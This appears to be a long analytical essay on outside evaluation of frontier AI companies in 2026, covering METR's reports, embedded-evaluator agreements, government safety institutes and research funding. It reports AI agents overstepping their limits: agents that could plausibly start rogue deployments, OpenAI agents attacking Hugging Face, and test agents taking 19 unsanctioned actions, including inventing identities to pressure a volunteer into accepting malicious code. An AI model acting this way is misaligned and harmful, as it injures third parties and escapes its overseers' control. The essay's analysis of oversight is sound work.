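Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. It assessed whole companies over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, instead of a single model just before release, so that it could repeat the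 exercise periodically.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. It expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this conclusion didn't need the caveats of earlier projects because of the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access. This is the best argument for negotiated access, because nobody could have shown that the risk was limited in this way by studying public models alone.

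Companies had previously required METR to submit certain reports for their approval. This time none of them had the right to approve the public report, but the terms still gave them considerable influence over it.

Any company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its unpublished information. All four named companies stayed, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth began the exercise and left. The right to leave could also influence METR even if no company used it, since a company that disliked a finding could leave and withdraw its information.

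The companies could remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

One week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. This advance review is the least worrying of the terms, since investigators commonly let the people they write about check the facts.

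METR also explains how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for arguing against a redaction. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible by itself. A careful writer would, for example, leave out a weak and marginal claim about anyone. But all the choices favoured the companies, and METR made them while it depended on the companies' goodwill. A report that treats four companies as a group also puts little pressure on the worst of them. Crash-test ratings put pressure on carmakers because buyers can see which car did worse.

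The same problem arose in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express reported that the investigators received the full set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. METR and Redwood Research said afterwards that they did not want to deter companies from calling in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this concern shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions.

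### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI soon said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

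Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter with five minimum conditions for such work. The evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should be open about their methods and the terms of their access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies could remove material for a limited time, but only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They ask for the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

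The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is one page long and has four safety measures. In one of them, the companies promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord contains no rules for these reviews. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

The companies then bargained over what they had promised. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. They worried that embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work, and another would have stopped an embedded evaluator from working at two companies at once. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position, at least towards some evaluators. Anthropic said that Reuters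 had not accurately described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

METR published its own terms on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day.

### What the two companies agreed to

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Mowshowitz sets out the terms of the separate agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

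| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access | Who may publish | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations, at present the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | One review | Limited | The evaluator, if Anthropic approves | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Anthropic, second tier | Not reported | Not reported | More information than in the first tier | The evaluator, without approval | Some information, but the evaluator may object publicly |
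| Anthropic, third tier (six METR staff) | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | Offices, hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, without approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may object publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six staff) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
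| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | First phase, length not reported | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | METR | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests, their results and some staff | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Confidential information |
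| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | Models' internal workings | Goodfire, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table, but its six staff there cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic withholds architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops the six from checking a doubtful finding with most of their own organisation.

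The exception for architecture could matter a great deal, because METR used this information in the Frontier Risk Report to judge whether companies could still follow their models' reasoning. An evaluator who has to ask permission to see the architecture may learn late that it has changed.

METR released its first publication under the new terms on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Their agreement let METR disclose the redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

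Anthropic's reason may well be sound. Publishing a technique that rivals can copy advances capabilities, and few advocates would want an evaluator to do that. But readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind of evidence other experts would most need to see. The right to announce a redaction helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't see the missing argument.

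Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval before it can publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. It also reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Both arrangements give evaluators a reason to please Anthropic.

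### Why critics think OpenAI's terms fall short

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking people to imagine an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues.

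Evaluators can request a document only if they know or guess that it exists, and they often learn of one from an engineer's chance remark. They lose this source of information when they cannot talk freely to staff. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers shortened a test to meet a release date, Apollo can look for records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. Asking might also reveal that someone talked, which staff are likely to worry about after the October dismissals.

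Critics also object to the choice of topics. OpenAI acknowledges that its first project with METR is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but not on its scope. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

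Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak now calls the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

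OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the assessors contributed to its rules. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

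A narrow scope has some merit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticises Anthropic's arrangement, saying that a small team with an employee's access also receives an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of its time keeping up. Six people with four months and a definite question may learn more than six who can read everything, provided that the company did not choose the question to suit itself.

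The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic also noted this lack in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), yet a month later it gave METR much wider access than OpenAI has given anyone. By November, OpenAI could also have adopted the conditions in the evaluators' letter or the terms METR had published.

### How the agreements compare with the letter and the accord

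Neither company meets all of the letter's conditions. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the letter's standard, but the letter makes no exception for architecture. SecureBio's need for approval plainly conflicts with full editorial control. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is also hard to reconcile with the rule against other significant commercial business. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

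OpenAI does better than Anthropic on diversity, with four organisations working on different subjects, while only METR has reached Anthropic's highest tier. But OpenAI falls well short on access. Its ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because the public knows least about those models.

The letter's exceptions allow much of what critics dislike. Its signatories accept redactions that protect critical intellectual property interests, and Anthropic could defend its November redactions on that ground. But they want the redactions to be temporary, which would at least let other experts check METR's reasoning once the secrets had lost their commercial value.

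Both companies appear to comply with the accord, but complying is easy, because a company could satisfy a bare promise to work with independent evaluators by inviting one organisation to run one small test. A vague promise signed at the White House is also useful to a company that wants to retreat from a more demanding one. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its agreements, it cited its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

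### The argument that evaluation gives companies cover

Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence think safety researchers should not evaluate companies' models at all, even on good terms. They argue that a test prevents harm only if somebody has to act on a bad result. If no law requires a company to stop, it can publish the report and continue. These critics know of no model whose release an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed.

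They also think evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. When leading experts warn that a technology might kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and development continues unless they find it. Even honest findings may mislead, since legislators who hear that today's model cannot cause a catastrophe may put off regulating the next one. Evaluators also rarely mention extinction in public, and people may find their silence reassuring.

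The critics' final complaint is that evaluation attracts people who might otherwise have campaigned, because it offers respectable, technically interesting work that does not require them to denounce a company. In the spring of 2026 METR hired policy staff, the founder of another nonprofit and researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Nobody knows how many of them would have become advocates, but people with their skills are scarce.

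Defenders answer that compulsory testing would require working evaluators. A legislature would need people who know how to run the tests, methods that hold up in a dispute, and some experience of how companies hide or misunderstand problems. If these already exist, the law mainly has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. Regulation has also advanced since critics first said that evaluators were waiting for laws that did not exist. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already place duties on developers, although neither lets an evaluator stop a dangerous project.

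American drug regulation supports both sides. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it, and it could rely on the Food and Drug Administration, which had decades of experience, to review the evidence. The agency's experience made the law workable, but Congress passed it because the public was angry about thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them abroad. Advocates who expect evaluation alone to lead to regulation overlook the role of public anger.

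The events of 2026 suggest that evaluation does more than calm people down. METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, which shocked Jacob Coxon before he resigned from Anthropic, gave campaigners evidence they could not have gathered themselves. But the attack had already happened, and the companies responded with promises that they soon tried to narrow.

The objection is therefore strongest against evaluators who accept conditions that would keep bad news private, because they lend a company credibility and give the public little. It is weaker against those who can publish without approval and say what the company withheld. Evaluators can also reduce the harm by stating in each report that they have no power to stop the company and that a test that finds no danger does not prove safety.

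### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The examiners work on site because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, and they try to spot dangerous practices before those practices hurt the public.

The main difference between bank examiners and METR is legal power. An American bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them its records or dismiss them. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove executives. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. It can ask for a document and complain publicly if Anthropic refuses, but it cannot force Anthropic to hand it over or to delay a model.

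METR is freer to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Examiners don't need publicity because their agency can act on what they find. Publication is almost the only way METR can change what a company does, so each redaction limits its influence more than confidentiality limits an examiner's.

Large banks also have whole teams of examiners, Krell notes, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He regards six researchers at a leading AI company as a pilot. Rotation matters because people who share an office for years tend to become friends, and METR's staff already have many friends in the industry. The field may be too small for much rotation.

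Examiners with legal power still have to be willing to use it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. But a law could at least remove the dependence that METR describes, by requiring companies to admit evaluators and letting someone other than the company choose them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics of the current arrangements want the state to regulate for this reason, and that they compare private AI auditors to accountants with conflicts of interest.

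## Government money, government posts and government advice

An advocate who wants the state to appoint evaluators has to consider how states treat the experts they fund and consult. The only precedent Muehlhauser named in *AI Risk & Opportunity* was K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made nanotechnology famous. The US government then spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, largely without him.

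### Drexler and the federal nanotechnology programme

Drexler wanted to build machines that would make products by putting molecules in exact positions. He outlined this idea, now usually called molecular manufacturing, in a scientific journal in 1981 and brought it to a wide audience with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the book he promised cheap goods and better medicine, but also warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became famous as "grey goo". Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to inform the public. In 1992 he testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore and published *Nanosystems*, a technical account of how such machines might work.

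In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and by 2005 federal agencies were spending about $1.2 billion a year under it. But the initiative defined nanotechnology as almost any work on structures smaller than 100 nanometres. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials science and electronics, and very little to Drexler's machines.

Three months after Clinton's speech, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in *Wired* that self-copying machines might end humanity and that scientists should give up some research. Chemists who had just gained a federal programme now had a reason to show that their work had nothing to do with Drexler's. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had promoted nanotechnology to policymakers and founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a molecular assembler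 would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would not fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler and his colleagues replied that Drexler had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, already assembles molecules without either problem.

The two men's last exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his design was mechanical and did not need enzymes. By then they were also arguing about public opinion. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," after meeting schoolchildren who feared self-copying robots.

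Two days later President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing. The final text called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already using. The National Research Council published the study in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how well systems like Drexler's would perform, and recommended experiments to test them. This was a much weaker conclusion than Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible, but the programme's priorities were already settled.

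Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, suggests that Drexler's supporters courted the public before they had done much technical work and spoke dismissively of chemistry. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly believed that it had brought Drexler's field a lot of money. They then worked to keep his supporters out. Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure whether any of this made a difference, since the field may have stalled simply because its central claims were doubtful. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

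Money is another possible explanation. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 2004 that scientists wanted dangerous nanotechnology to be seen as something from films so that serious work could continue with billion-dollar funding. Smalley may have fully believed his chemical arguments and also had a strong interest in their being right.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

When a government starts funding a subject, it usually asks scientists in neighbouring fields to review the proposals. If AI safety advocates call all machine learning researchers reckless, some of those researchers will probably review their grant proposals later. Advocates can criticise a company's decisions without treating everyone who trains models as an enemy.

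Technical work also has to come before governments want advice. Bioethics, another of Muehlhauser's cases, went much better than nanotechnology. American doctors had largely neglected the ethical questions raised by heart transplants and research scandals in the 1960s, so philosophers, theologians and others took them up. When government commissions and courts needed answers in the following decades, these people were the recognised experts, and they influenced early laws. He estimates that $10 million to $20 million from early funders probably played a major part.

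The change to the 2003 study suggests that advocates should watch a bill's definitions as closely as its budget. "Safety research" can include making chatbots more accurate. A programme meant to prevent catastrophes needs a stated purpose that excludes such work. Otherwise, officials may fund whatever their usual applicants already do.

Other parts of the story fit AI badly. Drexler warned about machines that nobody could build, whereas OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. Few leading chemists took his side, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in AI, have warned that it could cause human extinction. AI safety also has rich private funders, so it could survive exclusion from a federal programme.

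The case for avoiding popular outreach is weak today because the public already worries about AI and politicians have noticed. But the financial motive to dismiss warnings is much stronger than in 2003, because governments expect far more money and military power from AI than they did from nanotechnology.

### What a state offers and what it asks in return

A state can make rules that bind unwilling companies, and its findings carry more authority than a charity's. It can fund research for decades, and its budget does not depend on Anthropic's share price. It also has secret information, such as intelligence about foreign attempts to steal models, or the knowledge of biological weapons that a tester needs to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

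Secrecy is a serious drawback of some government work for researchers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Ted Budd (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Someone who works on such tests may learn that a model is dangerous and be unable to tell a former colleague. American security clearances also generally require citizenship, which rules out much of the field.

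Governments also choose the priorities. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American centre's parent body, the centre's staff test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They also assess rival countries' systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A researcher who joins to prevent catastrophes could end up helping to oppose a foreign safety law.

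Political loyalty can affect even the words staff use. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Scientists use that term for AI that surpasses people at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. Government researchers who want to explain that today's systems are not superintelligent, but that future ones might be, now have to do so without the usual terms.

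A civil service that takes six months to hire someone and pays a fraction of what companies do will struggle to keep up with new models. Britain partly solved this by letting its institute, AISI, work more like a start-up. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Grants and contracts

AISI also funds outside research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund whose first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also receive computing power, advice from AISI's scientists and, if they have something to sell, investment from private backers.

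Some of the money comes from AI companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, as are philanthropic funders and public bodies in Canada and Australia. OpenAI says it wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

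Pooling the money partly protects researchers who criticise OpenAI, but the company keeps some influence. The average award is about £450,000, so the fund would lose roughly twelve projects if OpenAI withdrew. The fund's expert advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It also includes Bengio and the head of Redwood Research, so company views are not the only ones represented. Even so, a fund like this should publish its rules for recusing board members who have a conflict of interest.

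The Alignment Project also shows that government money can be less dependable than it looks. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. By August AISI was saying on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university group that had hired someone in the hope of a second grant would have had to find the salary elsewhere.

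In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. The foundation's normal reviewers assessed the proposals, which made safety research more respectable in universities than a private grant could. The rules also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. That exclusion would have ruled out much of what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, and it is the kind of definition that Drexler's supporters failed to get. But a shared programme still depends on the state's budget. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the foundation's funding by more than half, and although Congress refused, applicants spent months not knowing what would happen.

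The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, buys technical help through contracts. In 2025 it invited bids for work worth about €9 million in total, divided into six lots whose subjects included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A contractor has less freedom than a grantee because the office specifies the work. But the office has legal powers over companies, so a contractor's test may one day help determine whether a company has broken the law.

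### Fellowships and government posts

Fellowship programmes place people with technical knowledge in government offices that could not otherwise afford them. Usually an outside organisation pays the fellow's salary for a year or two and the office supervises the work. The fellow learns how laws are made and often stays on.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is the best-known example in AI. It started in 2022 with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, while Congress was debating how to regulate AI, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the congressional committees on science and commerce. Critics told Politico that a billionaire's foundation was drawing attention from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also said that the licensing rules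 some advocates wanted would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the same funder. Horizon denied steering its fellows' work.

Politico had good evidence that the fellows had access to legislators, but little that they had changed policy. It did not identify a law that a fellow had altered to suit a funder, and Congress passed no licensing scheme. But a voter could reasonably object to a private donor paying the staff who brief legislators on a subject the donor cares about, even if the advice is excellent. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress, through a long-established programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

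If Horizon closed, legislators would still need advice, and more of it would come from lobbyists. The programme could answer much of the criticism by naming the donor who funds each fellow, letting host offices make the final choice of fellows, and recruiting people who disagree with the donor about which risks matter most.

Permanent posts carry more authority but can provoke more resistance. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and had founded the organisation that METR later split from. Before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency had threatened to resign over his links to effective altruism. Like Smalley's chemists, they feared that an outsider with alarming views would damage a respected institution. The institute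 appointed him anyway, but he had much stronger technical credentials than most advocates.

In Britain the move into government went more smoothly. Jade Leung, who had studied AI governance at Oxford and worked at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer and in 2025 also took over as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Researchers rarely get this close to a head of government by publishing papers. But the prime minister can end that access at any time, and an adviser who publicly criticises the government's AI policy will not keep the job for long.

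### How priorities changed in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. On the same day, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

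Researchers who study discriminatory algorithms lost a potential sponsor, but those who study catastrophic risk lost very little, because the new remit kept most of the dangers that worried them, and the institute launched the Alignment Project five months later. The word "security" may even have protected their work by making it attractive to ministers who cared more about crime and national defence than about AI ethics.

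The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre was to test models for threats to national security, look for hidden dangers in foreign systems and help companies write voluntary standards.

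Some advocates were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. This was a reasonable reading at the time, since the new government could have closed the institute. The testing did continue, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre would assess models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions.

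But the list of focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March began with spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, followed by tracking competition with China. The list included secure deployment, but not safety in the sense that the institute's founders had used the word.

The changes affected outside researchers even before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute had sent its partners a revised research agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". University scientists who wanted to keep working with the government had to accept a different stated purpose for the work.

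Since then the centre has struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan, first reported by The Information in October, to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. By November the centre still had no permanent head, and staff were reporting to the White House informally, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics quoted there fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports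 that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, ten times what it gets.

The clearest loss is the centre's published test results. In June Senator Budd, also a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing them. He argued that open findings help both researchers and companies, and praised the centre's earlier work on security flaws in Chinese models. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre, so neither party loyalty nor commercial interest fully explains the halt in publication. The centre has still posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. One example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a government that is more willing to publicise flaws in a rival country's models than in American ones.

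### Whether state funding silences researchers

AISI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence on the other side. The British government had good reasons to protect the AI companies. It wanted their investment, had signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had taken money from both for the Alignment Project. AISI also relies on the companies to let it test models with some safeguards switched off.

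AISI still published bad news about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July. It attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

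AISI also admitted that it had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not reconsidered the danger quickly enough as models improved. It planned to have METR, which receives some income from governments, review the incident. A public body that only wanted to please ministers would have been unlikely to disclose that it had exposed the public to its AI agents.

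One case is limited evidence. The agents had acted on GitHub, a public website, and AISI had to warn the people they had targeted, so it might not have been able to keep the incident secret for long. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation made a similar disclosure the same day, so the embarrassment was shared. AISI's disclosure also did not contradict any government policy. A harder test would be a finding that ministers had just bought an unsafe model for the health service.

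Still, the case shows that a government tester will not always protect the companies its ministers are courting. The British and American bodies seem to differ less in who funds them than in who can stop a report. AISI is part of a government department, so a minister could replace its leaders or change its remit, as happened in 2025. A researcher considering a post at either should ask who approves publication and whether that person has ever refused.

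### Defence money

Armed forces have paid for AI research since the field began, and their support has always depended on military need. In 1969 Congress barred the US defence department from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and the department's research agency, now DARPA, became much less willing to fund open-ended AI research. A safety group that relies on defence money can expect the same pressure to produce results with military uses.

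The best reason to take military funding is that armed forces will use AI whether or not safety researchers help them. A system that mistakes sunlight on clouds for missiles, as a Soviet satellite system did in 1983, could start a nuclear war. People who study how AI fails may be able to prevent such mistakes, but no civilian sponsor will give them access to those systems.

Some defence programmes have produced protection that everyone can use. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered millions of dollars in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The finalists had to release their systems publicly, so hospitals could benefit as well as armies. Attackers can also use these systems to look for flaws, but a defender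 who owns the software can repair it everywhere at once.

Opponents reply that armies often hold back a weapon because it is unreliable. In an invented example, a targeting system picks the wrong target one time in ten, so an army uses it on only ten drones, which each attack once a day and together hit one wrong target a day. If a safety team cuts the error rate to one in a hundred and the army then sends out 1,000 drones, they hit ten wrong targets a day, although the system is ten times as safe. A rival that sees the drones will want its own and may not wait for a safety team. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, danger grows with the enmity between competitors, and enmity is greatest between hostile armies.

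The mathematician Norbert Wiener acted on a similar view in 1947, when he publicly refused to give a paper on guided missiles to an engineer who was working on them. His refusal made scientists discuss their responsibility for weapons, which is usually the most that one person's refusal can achieve, though it probably did not delay any missile. Safety researchers have a further reason to be careful, because an international agreement on AI would need the trust of Chinese scientists, who may not believe a group that the Pentagon pays.

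A useful test of a project is whether its sponsor would be glad if an enemy copied the result. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons pass, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. Better ways to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, or to detect that an AI system has received false data, would also pass, but a more accurate targeting system would not.

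The test only works if the researcher can publish. Since 1985 American policy has been to leave basic research at universities unrestricted wherever possible, even when the government pays for it. A university group can therefore often accept defence money and still publish a safeguard. If the work is classified, the safeguard protects only one side.

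## Lobbying, campaigning and the charge of regulatory capture

Advocates can influence a government without taking its money or working for it. Some help legislators write better laws, and others try to make voters care enough that legislators feel they have to act. The two kinds of work need different skills and often interfere with each other.

### Inside and outside work

Inside work means drafting bills, briefing officials and testifying at hearings. An American legislator may have one assistant who covers AI along with several other subjects. A lobbyist who brings that assistant a workable definition, answers to the likely objections and a list of supporters saves the assistant weeks of work, and may get their own wording into the law in return.

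This influence depends on trust, which a lobbyist can lose through one wrong fact or one public attack on an ally. Inside advocates therefore have a reason to ask for less than they think necessary. Someone who believes only a halt can prevent catastrophe might spend a year on a clause about incident reports, because that is the only clause the office will discuss.

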